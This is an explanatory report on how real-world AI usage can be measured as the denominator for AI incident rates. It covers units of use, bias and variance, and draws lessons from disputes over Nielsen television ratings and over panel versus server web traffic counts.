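# Measuring Real-World AI Usage for Risk Monitoring

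## What usage figures are for and what they count

AI usage measurement means finding out how much people and organisations use AI systems, who those users are and what they do with the systems. Most figures come from three kinds of source. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems to users or to other businesses, count usage from their own records. Statistical offices and researchers run surveys. Commercial firms estimate visits to websites, largely from panels, which are groups of people who let a firm record their behaviour to represent a whole population. People often use figures produced for investors or advertisers in calculations about safety, jobs or law, and whether a figure suits that purpose depends on what it counted.

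Safety is where the need is plainest. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing advanced AI. That is growth of about 2.4 times in two years. The systems may have become more dangerous, or more people may have used them, or journalists may have written up more of what went wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate these three causes, and one line of arithmetic ties them together:

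recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting share

Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred. The reporting share is the fraction of incidents that are recorded. If the reporting share stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, the 2.4-fold rise in recorded incidents is consistent with different changes in risk, depending on exposure. If exposure also grew 2.4 times, AI was as dangerous per use in 2025 as in 2023. If exposure grew tenfold, incidents per use fell by about three quarters.

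Use probably grew much faster than incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combined user counts, message counts, computing volume and corporate spending into one index, which rose about 19 times between 2023 and 2025. Its index of incidents rose less than four times. The comparison uses only three yearly data points, and the lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has an interest in AI looking insurable. More useful here is the finding that the estimate of usage growth varied by a factor of two depending on which series the index included. Removing ChatGPT's weekly users raised the estimate to 34 times, while removing the monthly users of Google's Gemini lowered it to 15.

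### Three purposes

An incident rate needs a denominator that matches the harm. To study chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to count only the conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, because most conversations have nothing to do with the subject. If such conversations become a larger share of all use, a rate based on total use rises even though the chatbot handles each one as before. The denominator should therefore measure exposure by type of use. For self-driving cars, California collects the miles driven. For deepfake software, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, had to rely on the number of "stars" that programmers had given the tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a poor measure of how often people made deepfakes.

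Estimating AI's effects on society, such as those on employment, schooling or loneliness, requires a representative sample of people, including those who do not use AI, because they are the comparison group. Usage records tend to tilt towards the heaviest users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who were active on Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. A random sample of conversations will therefore include heavy users far more often than their share of the population warrants. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and academic co-authors, found that early-career employees sent many more messages through ChatGPT Enterprise than senior colleagues did, so message counts over-represent junior staff. The study also leaves out what the same employees did on personal accounts,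 which limits its coverage, meaning the share of real use that a method can observe.

The third purpose is legal. Some laws, among them the European Union's rules for very large online platforms, impose duties on services above a certain number of users. Such a law needs a count that two competent parties would agree on and that a regulator or court could check. Somebody has to decide in advance how to treat duplicate accounts, automated traffic and people who never log in. A count that is 10% too high every year doesn't distort an estimate of growth, but close to a threshold the same error decides whether a duty applies. The law may not require any information about what users did, so a count that meets the legal requirements can be nearly useless for calculating an incident rate.

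### Units of use

People are the hardest unit of usage to count, because one person may hold two accounts, a family may share one, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop shows up as two devices. Providers usually report "active users" instead, meaning accounts or devices that used the service at least once in a stated period, normally a week or a month. They can also count activity: conversations, the messages within them, or tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) that language models process and providers bill by. For AI agents, which carry out a job over many steps on their own, the natural unit is the task. Other measures include total chat time, which Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, wants providers to share, and spending, which Trout and colleagues used.

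A small invented service makes the differences visible. In a month of exactly four weeks, 100 people use a writing assistant:

- Sixty of them try it once, spread evenly over the month, for one conversation of two messages.
- Thirty come back every week, on a phone and a laptop, for two conversations of five messages each.
- Nine use it on all 20 working days, for five conversations a day of ten messages each. Each has two devices and also two accounts, one for work and one private, and uses both every week.
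- One is a software developer who gives it 200 agent tasks, each started with a single message and each consuming 500,000 tokens.

An ordinary message and its answer take 500 tokens together, and each agent task also counts as one conversation.

| Unit | Total for the month | Share from the 60 one-time users | Share from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 60% | 1% |
| Accounts (monthly active users) | 109 | 55% | 1% |
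| Devices | 139 | 43% | 1% |
| Accounts in an average week (weekly active users) | 64 | 23% | 2% |
| Conversations | 1,400 | 4% | 14% |
| Messages | 10,520 | 1% | 2% |
| Tokens | 105,160,000 | under 0.1% | 95% |
| Agent tasks | 200 | 0% | 100% |

The totals range from 64 to 105 million, and all of them are correct, but each gives a different picture of who uses the service. Most accounts belong to people who used it only once, while a single developer used most of the tokens.

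The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. Suppose the service gets four complaints of harm this month and six the next, and the only other change is that the developer doubles the number of agent tasks. Complaints per monthly active user rise by half and complaints per conversation rise by 31%, but complaints per token fall by 23%. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that "the denominator defines the question." If the complaints are about agents deleting files, the relevant rate is complaints per task, which falls by a quarter. If they are about bad advice to people in distress, none of the eight totals is a suitable denominator, because the service has not counted conversations with people in distress.

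*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites figures of about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week for ChatGPT by July 2025. That averages roughly 26 messages per user a week, but probably few users send close to that number if activity is as uneven as it is on Copilot.

Token counts are the worst guide to how many people use AI. China's data agency reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, against about 100 billion in early 2024, a 1,400-fold rise cited in *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026). Even if all 1.4 billion people in China were using AI by then, the number of users could have grown that fast only from a base of about a million. The rest of the rise has to be more tokens per person. Some of that is extra activity, but some depends on the technology. Trout and colleagues point out that models which reason at length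 before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginally better result. The amount of text in a token also varies, and Aun and colleagues note that identical content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT Enterprise's output in tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted it. These figures show that the system produced far more text, but not that people used it for four or seven times as much work.

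The number of users also depends on the time window. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from OECD.AI, estimates that 27% of the population across 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in an average month of late 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the past three months. Microsoft's figure, for a six-month window, was 30%. A longer window should include more users, so the window alone can't explain why Microsoft's figure is lower than Eurostat's. The figures also cover different countries and age ranges, and they count different kinds of use. A Eurostat respondent may have counted AI summaries above search results, whereas OECD.AI counted only visits to chatbot websites, not the use of phone apps.

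### Reliability, validity and error

The concepts of reliability and validity from measurement theory help to sort out such disagreements. A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated on the same thing, and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. A method can be reliable without being valid. Lin and colleagues give the example of California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report disengagements, the moments when the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. A company could log every disengagement without error. But the companies chose their own roads, vehicles and test conditions, so a low rate might mean a good car or an easy route, and the reports could not validly rank the companies by safety. Similarly, a provider that repeats its count of weekly accounts will get the same number, but that number is not a valid count of people.

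The OECD.AI team found that its country figures correlated with Eurostat's at 0.63 and with Microsoft's at 0.78 (a value of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This agreement is decent evidence that people in Singapore use chatbots more than people in most other countries, but poor evidence for any particular level of use, since two methods that miss the same usage will agree with each other and both come out too low.

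Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average result the method would give over many repetitions. Variance is the spread of those repetitions around their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, is their sum:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each error is the difference between the estimate and the method's average estimate, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the estimates' deviations from their own average cancel out.

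A larger sample reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias. Suppose 30% of adults use a chatbot each week, but the share is 36% among people who would join a web panel, because they tend to be keener on the technology. The bias is 6 percentage points. With 1,000 members, random sampling adds a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.5 points, and the typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 6.2 points. With 100,000 members, the standard deviation drops to 0.15 points, but the total error only drops to 6.0. A truly random sample of 100 adults would be more accurate, with no bias and a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

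Provider counts are the extreme case. A company that counts every record has almost no sampling variance, so nearly all the remaining error is bias, which billions of records do not reduce. A bias that stays proportionally constant cancels out of a growth rate, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute levels. But a bias that changes over time distorts the growth rate too. If people move from chatbot websites to phone apps, for example, a measure based on websites will understate growth, with no sign of the error in the data.

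The formula also assumes that someone has chosen the right quantity to measure. A perfect token count has zero bias as a measure of tokens, but that does not make it a valid measure of how many people use AI.

### The comparison with television and web audiences

Usage figures for television and the web have been contested for decades. Advertisers paid according to audience size, so a measurement error moved revenue from one company to another. Disputes over home panels and web traffic persisted because the broadcasters and publishers being measured had a stake in the result. AI providers are in a similar position. Lin and colleagues observe that the operator of an AI system often holds the most complete exposure data and may also have an interest in the outcome. Outsiders see little of these data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13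 AI companies on what they disclose, and usage after release was among the most opaque subjects.

AI providers and broadcasters have different incentives. A broadcaster selling advertising wanted to report a large audience, and the advertiser had good reason to dispute the figure. An AI provider benefits from a high usage figure when it is seeking investment or when the figure is the denominator of an incident rate, and from a low one when usage is close to a legal threshold. There is also no obvious counterpart to the advertiser, a paying customer who loses money if the figure is wrong. Insurers might become one. Trout and colleagues want them to work with providers to track policyholders' AI use.

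The analogy with television audience figures is weakest on content. Those figures are used to set prices, so buyers need to know how many people watched and what sort of people they were, but not what they said. Risk monitoring does need some record of what people said, because a request for a recipe and a request for help with an overdose can be the same length and look identical in a count of messages. People who would let a meter record which channel they watch may well refuse to let it record their conversations, and those who refuse are likely to be the ones with the most sensitive things to say.

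Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. A panel of 5,000 people can measure the audience of a popular programme quite well. But if one person in a thousand discusses self-harm with a chatbot in a given week, the panel will contain about five of them, and chance alone could easily make it two or nine.

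## How television ratings measure a nation from a panel of homes

Nielsen, an American company, estimates what more than 300 million people watch on television by metering about 41,000 homes. Its figures set the price of 95% of U.S. broadcast and cable advertising time, about $65 billion of spending a year, according to *A maverick CEO is fighting to keep TV's Nielsen ratings on top* (Tully, 2022). The companies that buy and sell this time have found errors at nearly every step of Nielsen's method, and AI usage figures may have errors at the same steps.

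### From a living room to a rating

Nielsen starts with a universe estimate, the estimated size of the population, or of a group within it, to which it scales up its results. For television, this covers how many homes have a set, whether they receive programmes by cable, satellite, antenna or internet, and who lives in them. Since early 2026 Nielsen has taken these numbers from DASH, a survey that the polling organisation NORC runs twice a year for the Advertising Research Foundation. The 2025 survey consisted of a little over 9,000 online interviews and 1,500 face to face, according to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing*. About 300 people a year prefer the telephone; they tend to be much older, and some have no internet connection.

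Nielsen then has to persuade a sample of homes to accept a meter. Some refuse and others drop out, and if those people watch differently from the ones who take part, the panel has nonresponse bias, however many homes it includes. Ceril Shagrin worked at Nielsen for 27 years before joining the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. At a July 2005 Senate Commerce Committee hearing on a bill to tighten oversight of ratings, she testified that no measuring device can remove the bias of a sample that misrepresents the population (*S. 1372, The FAIR Ratings Act*, 2011). Language was one obstacle to recruiting a representative sample, and Nielsen did not finish translating its recruitment materials into Spanish until June 2005.

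A meter in each home records what is on the screen but cannot detect who is in the room, so panel members use a remote control to show who is watching. When people forget to log in or the equipment breaks, Nielsen has no usable record for that home or person and leaves it out of the day's ratings. The industry calls this faulting.

Next comes weighting, which makes the usable records add up to the population:

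weight = estimated number of people in a group ÷ usable panel members in that group

If the universe estimate for a group is 12 million people and the panel has 3,000 usable members from that group, each member represents 4,000 people. If 1,000 of them provide no usable data one day, each of the remaining 2,000 represents 6,000. Nielsen's actual weighting balances many characteristics at once, but any such method assumes that the missing members of a group watched the same things as the rest.

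The published rating is the weighted number of viewers divided by the universe estimate, so a rating of 10% means that a tenth of the population watched. A share is the percentage of all viewing that went to one channel or service. If the universe estimate for a group is 10% too high, the audience that Nielsen reports for that group is also 10% too high, even if every meter works perfectly.

Before people meters, viewers kept paper diaries of what they watched. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana complained at the 2005 hearing that the diary had not changed since the 1950s and was still used at more than 150 local stations. In some markets Nielsen combined diaries with a simpler meter on the set. Diaries depend on viewers' memory and diligence. Kathy Crawford, an executive at the advertising agency MindShare, testified that as many as 14% of returned diaries were unusable, and some never came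 back. Nielsen introduced people meters for its national ratings in the 1980s, under pressure from the industry and a potential competitor, AGB. In 2001 it began measuring a single city, Boston, the same way, with what it called the Local People Meter.

### What 41,000 homes can detect

Even a panel with no bias has sampling error, because a different 41,000 homes would have given a slightly different answer. For a simple random sample of n homes and a true rating p, 95% of estimates fall within this distance of the truth:

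margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 41,000, the margin is 0.0029, or about 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the margin for smaller audiences and the number of homes needed to reduce the margin to 3% of the rating.

| True rating | Panel homes watching | Margin in points | Margin as a share of the rating | Homes for a 3% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,100 | ±0.29 | ±3% | 38,000 |
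| 1% | 410 | ±0.10 | ±10% | 423,000 |
| 0.1% | 41 | ±0.03 | ±31% | 4.3 million |
| 0.01% | 4 | ±0.01 | ±97% | 43 million |

The margin of error shrinks in percentage points as the audience gets smaller, which can make small ratings look precise. But it grows relative to the rating, by about tenfold for each hundredfold fall in the audience. This relative margin depends on the number of homes in which the behaviour occurs, and the other 40,000 or so homes add almost no precision. Real panels have somewhat larger margins than the formula gives, because unequal weights raise the variance and people in the same home tend to watch the same things.

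Advertisers also want results for narrow groups, which are measured from fewer homes. If a group lives in 3% of homes, the panel has 1,230 such homes, and a 10% rating within the group has a margin of error of ±1.7 points. Karthik Rao, then Nielsen's chief operating officer, told Tully that the panel's samples for many programmes had become too small as viewers spread across more services.

A panel as large as Nielsen's would measure rare uses of AI better than the 5,000 people imagined earlier, but it would still be too small to track them reliably. If someone in one home in a thousand talked to a chatbot about self-harm in a given week, the panel would include about 41 such homes. If the true rate then rose by a quarter, a second sample would include about 51. Chance alone produces a gap of ten or more between two such samples nearly a third of the time, so nobody could tell whether the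 problem had got worse. This calculation assumes no nonresponse bias, and maintaining a panel of that size takes a company with billions in revenue.

### The Local People Meter dispute, 2004–05

Nielsen launched the Local People Meter in New York in June 2004, Los Angeles in July, Chicago in August and San Francisco in September. Broadcast stations got lower ratings from it than they had from diaries, which may have corrected an earlier overcount. Someone filling in a diary probably remembers a favourite show on a major station better than twenty minutes on a cable channel, and the average home by then had more than 100 channels.

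Broadcasters offered another explanation, that the new system undercounted Black and Hispanic viewers. Patrick Mullen, the president of Tribune Broadcasting, told the Senate committee that on an average day in the week ending 10 July 2005, the New York ratings left out the viewing of nearly a third of the Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in the sample. Tribune owned 26 stations and had money at stake. But the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which audited the New York service in 2004 for the industry's Media Rating Council, also found "excessive and excessively disproportionate faulting". It found errors in how Nielsen had classified panel members by race and origin, which distort the weighting too, because a person in the wrong group gets the wrong weight.

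A high fault rate does not by itself reveal how wrong a rating is. Suppose 6% of the men with working records watched a programme, and 9% of the missing third did. The true rating is 7%, but weighting the remaining men up to the full group gives 6%, an undercount of one seventh. If 6% of the missing men watched, there is no bias at all. If only 3% did, the published rating is too high. In general:

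bias = missing share × (rating among those counted − rating among those missing)

Weighting by age and race cannot help here, because the missing men and the counted men belong to the same group.

Susan Whiting, Nielsen's chief executive, replied that new methods usually produce different ratings and that the new ones reflected actual behaviour better. Whiting added that Nielsen's clients had conflicting interests and it could not please them all. In May 2005 the company had begun coaching panel members, paying them performance incentives and mailing them reminders, to reduce fault rates and the gaps between groups. Crawford went further and called fault rates a "red herring". Crawford said the older combination of meters and diaries had even higher fault rates, including for viewers of colour, and that broadcasters had accepted it without complaint while it gave them higher ratings. The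 new samples were also larger and included more African American and Hispanic households.

Crawford's comparison is a good argument against going back to diaries, but a weaker defence of the New York figures for young Black and Hispanic men. A system can be more accurate for the whole city and still be badly wrong about one group. To settle whether the figures for these men were right, Nielsen would have needed to find out what the missing men had watched.

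The usual fallback, a comparison with the old method, was also unreliable. George Ivie, who ran the Media Rating Council, testified that New York's existing meter and diary service had deteriorated while Nielsen was introducing the new one. He added that a media campaign in the city might have affected households' willingness to take part, so publicity may have altered the sample. In San Francisco, Nielsen launched the new service without first giving clients figures comparing the two methods. Anyone who replaces one measure of AI use with another will face the same problem unless they run both together for a while.

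### The pandemic undercount, 2020–21

In 2005 both sides knew the fault rates they were arguing over. Fifteen years later, Nielsen denied a much larger fault for most of a year. From February 2020 to February 2021, meters misreported viewing in 9,400 of its 41,000 panel homes, or 23%. Some sent faulty signals that undercounted the audience, and others sent nothing. The company had put off repair visits because of COVID-19.

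From the summer of 2020, the networks complained that viewing could not be falling sharply while families were shut in at home with their televisions. Tully reports that David Kenny, by then Nielsen's chief executive, insisted that the ratings were as reliable as ever. In May 2021 Nielsen conceded that they were not, and it eventually acknowledged that its reports had understated viewing by 1% to 6%.

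Losing homes at random would hardly have mattered, because having 31,600 good homes instead of 41,000 widens the margin on a 10% rating only from 0.29 to 0.33 points. The bias was the larger problem. At the top of Nielsen's range, a 6% undercount would turn a true rating of 10% into 9.4%, and that 0.6-point error is about twice the sampling margin. At the bottom, a 1% undercount would turn it into 9.9%, an error too small to distinguish from chance in a single rating. For a programme with a 0.1% rating, even a 6% undercount is small next to the sampling margin, which is 31% of the rating.

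But sampling errors fall on both sides of the true figure and largely cancel over a season of programmes, while an undercount does not cancel. The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), the networks' trade association, put the lost advertising revenue at $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion, roughly 2.5% to 3.5% of a year's spending. The VAB has an interest in a high estimate, though Nielsen neither confirmed nor contested it. In December 2021 Nielsen disclosed that it had also been undercounting viewing in places such as bars and restaurants since September 2020, an error the VAB valued at a further $700 million.

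A fault in nearly a quarter of the panel could go unacknowledged for so long because a home with a broken meter can look like a home with the television off. If the whole 6% shortfall came from the 9,400 homes, and they otherwise watched as much as everyone else, about a quarter of their viewing went unrecorded. A loss of that size is hard to tell from a change in habits, especially in a year when everyone's habits changed. An AI company whose logging failed in one version of its app could undercount usage in a similar way, and there would be no advertisers or networks to complain about it.

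Kenny later admitted to having communicated badly, but also told Tully that the broadcasters were campaigning chiefly to hide how fast streaming was taking their audience. His claim had some merit. Cable and broadcast had 63% of viewing time in December 2021, against an estimated 95% three years earlier, which gave the networks a reason to exaggerate the error, but the undercount was real. Despite their anger, no major television customer had withdrawn significant business from Nielsen by early 2022, although the company had lost its accreditation, a formal finding by an outside body that a service meets published standards.

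### Big Data + Panel

To make up for small samples, Nielsen added records from equipment that people already had at home. Cable and satellite boxes send back which channel a household has on and when. Many smart televisions identify what is on the screen by automatic content recognition, which compares the picture or sound with a library of known programmes. Streaming companies supply data from their own apps. The resulting system, Big Data + Panel, combines 42,000 panel homes with data from 45 million households and 75 million devices, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If those 45 million households were a random sample, the margin of error on a 0.1% rating would fall from 31% of the rating to about 1%.

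Homes whose cable boxes, televisions or streaming devices report viewing are not a random sample. Nielsen could get data on only about a third of the cable and streaming audience in 2022, because many companies would not share theirs. Homes that use only an antenna have no cable box to record their viewing. The data also often omit a household's other sets, which Radio & Television Business Report's *New DASH Data Finds At-Home TV Measurement 'Gaps'* (2026) describes as a major flaw in relying on a single manufacturer's televisions or streaming devices.

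Above all, the devices record what is on but not who is watching. So Nielsen buys address and marketing data and uses a machine-learning model to estimate who lives in each home and which of them is watching. Such a model can err in the same direction across millions of homes. One of Nielsen's models made households look older than they were until the company revised it in August 2026. According to *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* (Rijo, 2026), such a skew lowers the measured audience among younger viewers, whom advertisers spend a large share of their money to reach.

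Nielsen kept the panel so it could check the model's estimates of who was watching. Panel members log in, which gives the company a record to compare with those estimates. Kenny, who used to run the Weather Company, compared the panel to the balloons and aircraft that forecasters still send into storms.

The big data give a precise count of television sets, but estimates of how many people are watching, and who they are, still depend on the panel's small sample. Suppose the devices show a programme on in 2 million homes, and panel homes tuned to it have 1.5 viewers on average, giving an audience of 3 million. Thousands of panel homes contribute to that average for a hit, but only about 42 do for a programme with a 0.1% rating, and fewer still for any one age group.

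*TV networks see historic ratings drops under Nielsen Big Data + Panel* (The Current, 2025) reports the VAB's claim that ratings at 158 networks fell by an average of 18% among viewers aged 25 to 54 under the new system. The drop was 23% for cable networks, and 30% with news and sport excluded. Nielsen called a VAB study of the system "seriously flawed and manipulated", Front Office Sports reports. Nielsen objected that the study counted only live viewing, although the industry normally includes viewing later the same day, and that it left out viewing away from home. Those faults would be serious if Nielsen is right, but outsiders have little to go on, since the VAB represents companies that lost ratings and Nielsen sells the system.

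### The 2026 dispute over universe estimates

Until 2026 Nielsen drew its universe estimates entirely from its own volunteer panels, according to *Delayed Nielsen Data Will Show Traditional TV Back on Top (for Now)* (Coffee, 2026). This method is partly circular. If homes with cable are less willing to join, the panel will include too few of them, and so will the estimate meant to correct the shortfall. In September 2025 the Media Rating Council asked Nielsen to use an independent source, and in January 2026 the company adopted DASH.

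DASH found more people with traditional television than Nielsen had been assuming. The effect was largest in the public eye in the Gauge, Nielsen's monthly report on how viewing time divides between streaming, cable and broadcast. Nielsen had planned to release the February report on 17 March, using the new estimates, but put it off by a week after some streaming companies asked for more information. Coffee published the unreleased figures during the delay. When the report came out, Nielsen had gone back to the old basis, as MediaPost's *Nielsen February Gauge Report Shows Little Change* describes. As a result there are two versions of the same month:

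| Share of US television viewing | January, old estimates | February, old estimates | February, new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 47.0% | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Broadcast and cable | 42.7% | 41.7% | 47.4% |
| YouTube | 12.5% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Peacock | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Streaming companies wanted to know how much of their apparent loss was real, since February also had the Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics. On the old estimates, streaming gained a point that month, so the change of method accounts for the whole fall. That change also reversed which kind of television was ahead.

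Much of the argument was about broadband-only homes, which have an internet connection but no cable, satellite or antenna. Suppose streaming makes up 90% of viewing in these homes and 20% in all others, and every home watches for the same number of hours. If 40% of homes are broadband-only, streaming's national share is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. If 30% are, the share is 41%, even though viewing within each type of home is the same. The Television Bureau of Advertising, which represents local stations, argued in MediaPost's *TVB* that too high an estimate of broadband-only homes inflates streaming and undercounts traditional television.

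The first DASH estimates had their own bias because they used survey data from 2024. The number of cable households was falling by nearly 4 million a year, from 72 million in 2022 towards a forecast 57 million in 2026. Two years of losses at that pace would equal about 6% of all homes with a television. If most of those homes went broadband-only, the delay alone would change streaming's share by around four points, using the invented viewing habits above. The true figure for February was therefore probably between the published and leaked ones, and not necessarily closer to the one from the newer method.

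Each side again favoured the estimate that suited it. Nielsen told Advanced Television, in *Nielsen delays The Gauge after methodology adjustment* (2026), that a committee of more than 80 of its clients had pushed for DASH. It decided to keep the old basis for the Gauge until the autumn "to minimize trend breaks", according to a letter quoted by Daily Research News. But in February Nielsen had already switched the ratings used to trade advertising to the new estimates. For months it published two sets of figures on different bases, and the better-known set, the Gauge, favoured streaming during the main selling season. The VAB accused Nielsen of knowingly restoring an undercount, and MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026) called the Gauge's data "bogus". Kenny's old explanation, that broadcasters attack the measurement because their audiences are shrinking, fits this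 episode less well, because an independent, though dated, survey supported the broadcasters.

On 31 August 2026 Nielsen made seven changes to the ratings used for trading, and between them they touch most steps of the process:

- It adjusted the DASH estimates for the age of the survey data, which should move them some way back towards streaming, and combined a census survey with a second one to improve its count of Spanish-speaking homes.
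- It made more use of wrist-worn devices that pick up a programme's sound, so that panel members need not log in. Winslow (2026), in *Nielsen Details Improvements to Audience Measurement Capabilities*, reports that the company expects a more accurate count of people watching together.
- It revised the model that had made homes look too old, and the weighting that merges panel and device data.
- It changed how it allows for viewing that smart televisions miss, and how it groups one supplier's devices into households.

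Nielsen warned clients that there was "no guarantee for increased ratings". Because all seven changes were introduced at the same time, a network whose ratings moved in September could not tell from the published figures which change was responsible.

The August Gauge, the last to use the old method, came out on 22 October with streaming at 49.6% of US TV time and YouTube at a record 15.8%, according to *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). Nielsen held back the September and October figures to publish them together after a one-time adjustment. Any difference from August will therefore reflect both changes in viewing and the change in how Nielsen counts it. A chatbot company's growth figures would have the same problem if it redefined an active user halfway through the year. Hernan Lopez, a media consultant, had told Coffee in March that Nielsen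 needed to apply the new method to the previous year as well. Nielsen has promised clients additional back data for that purpose.

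## Web traffic estimates, from websites to chatbots

A television broadcaster cannot see who is watching, but a website's server handles every request for a page, so the site's owner should be able to count visitors without a sample. In September 2007 the publisher Condé Nast counted 1.8 million visitors to Style.com, the online home of *Vogue*. Of the two main panel firms, Comscore reported 421,000 and Nielsen//NetRatings reported 497,000, according to Arkansas Online (2007). Advertisers used the panel figures to help set prices, so the gap cost Condé Nast money. Outside estimates of chatbot use rely on the same methods and have many of the same errors.

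### Server counts and panel counts

A server recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, a small text file with an identifying number that the site stores in the visitor's browser. If a browser requests a page without the site's cookie, the server issues a new number and counts a new "unique visitor". Log-ins are more reliable because an account keeps its number when the cookie disappears, although someone with two accounts still counts twice.

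A panel firm instead installs software on the computers of people who agree to it, records the sites they visit and scales the results up to the population, much as Nielsen does for television. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) describes a third approach, which collects traffic data from internet service providers and other parts of the network. Outsiders need panel or network data to compare rival sites, because normally only a site's owner can see its server records.

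A server counts someone who reads a site at home and at work as two visitors. A panel firm can avoid this double counting if it tracks both computers, but many employers banned tracking software, and publishers complained that the panels missed much of the browsing done in offices. Comscore responded in *The Challenges of Reconciling Panel-Based and Server-Based Unique Visitor Counts* (2007) that employees of companies that allowed the software could represent the rest. This works only if both groups browse alike. With chatbots, the method could overstate or understate use at work. For example, it would overstate use if a bank that bans tracking software also bans ChatGPT.

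Most of the Style.com gap arose simply because Condé Nast counted visitors worldwide, while the panel figures covered only the United States. Comscore's worldwide estimate was 1.28 million, about three times its American figure, and Condé Nast's count was 1.4 times that worldwide estimate. The gap for Digg, a site where users ranked news stories, is harder to explain by geography. Its servers recorded 10.8 million American visitors in July 2007, while Comscore estimated 4.6 million and NetRatings 4.7 million.

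The two panels' agreement on Digg is weak evidence that they were right, since both could have missed the same office workers. They also disagreed about some other sites. For August 2006, Pew Research Center's *Measuring Online Traffic* (2006) lists Yahoo! News at 29.2 million visitors according to NetRatings and 33.8 million according to Comscore, while for CNN, NetRatings had the higher figure.

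### The cookie-deletion study

Comscore blamed deleted cookies for most of the difference between server and panel counts of website audiences. It published its evidence in April 2007 as *Cookie-Based Counting Overstates Size of Web Site Audiences* and its full method that June as *The Impact of Cookie Deletion*, by Abraham, Meierhoefer and Lipsman (2007). The researchers recorded every identifying number that Yahoo!'s cookie had on each of about 400,000 home computers in Comscore's American panel during December 2006.

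| Cookie deletions in the month | Share of computers | Average cookies per computer | Share of all cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 1.5 | 42% |
| One to three | 24% | 2.4 | 23% |
| Four or more | 7% | 12.5 | 35% |
| All computers | 100% | 2.5 | 100% |

A server that counted cookies would therefore have reported 2.5 visitors per computer. Without the 7% of computers whose owners or security software deleted cookies most often, the average would have been about 1.7.

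Deletion explains only part of the surplus. Computers with no deletions averaged 1.5 cookies, because people used more than one browser or had separate accounts on the machine. These computers accounted for nearly a quarter of all cookies beyond the first on each machine. Some of those extra cookies belonged to different members of a family, so it was correct to count them as separate visitors.

The factor of 2.5 is also close to a maximum. Deleting cookies inflates a site's monthly count only if visitors return within the month, and Yahoo! was among the most visited sites in the country. Comscore nevertheless pointed out that Digg's count was 2.3 times Comscore's, and called this "completely consistent" with the study. That is true only if Digg's readers returned and deleted cookies about as often as Yahoo!'s did, which Comscore had not shown.

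About 12% of browsers also blocked cookies altogether, and the study left out those computers. Counting them by internet address, the number that identifies a connection, was even less accurate, because the typical home computer had 10.5 addresses in a month. Foreign visitors could inflate a count meant to cover only Americans almost fivefold. These errors multiply, so a site whose count was 2.5 times too high from cookie deletion and 4.5 times too high from foreign visitors would report more than 11 times its true American audience.

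In a post on the day of the first release, Comscore (2007) acknowledged that the study had "some direct benefits" for its business. Three earlier studies, one of them by its rival NetRatings, had also found that at least 30% of users deleted cookies in a month, so the deletion rate is well supported. The factor of 2.5, however, depends on one company's panel and one very popular site.

### The publishers demand audits

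Three days after the April release, Randall Rothenberg, head of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), sent both panel firms an open letter, reprinted in full in ClickZ's *IAB Takes ComScore and NetRatings to Task* (2007). The IAB's members accounted for about 86% of American online advertising, and in some cases their server counts were two to three times as high as the panel figures, a gap Rothenberg called "far beyond any legitimate margin of sampling error". He argued that the panels undercounted or ignored parts of the population. He asked the firms for a timetable for independent audits, not for them to accept the publishers' own counts. The audits would be done by the Media Rating Council, which had commissioned the audit of Nielsen's New York service.

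Comscore (2007) replied on 23 April that its methods would stand up to an audit, that the Advertising Research Foundation was already evaluating them, and that many clients were using panel data to correct their server counts. Daily Research News Online's *IAB Calls for Timetable after NetRatings and comScore Respond* (2007) reports that NetRatings' chief executive, William Pulver, expressed surprise at the letter because his company had already completed the Council's preliminary audit. The IAB welcomed both replies and asked again for dates. Rothenberg told MediaPost, in *IAB Declares War On Web Measurement Firms*, that the industry had been requesting audits since 1999.

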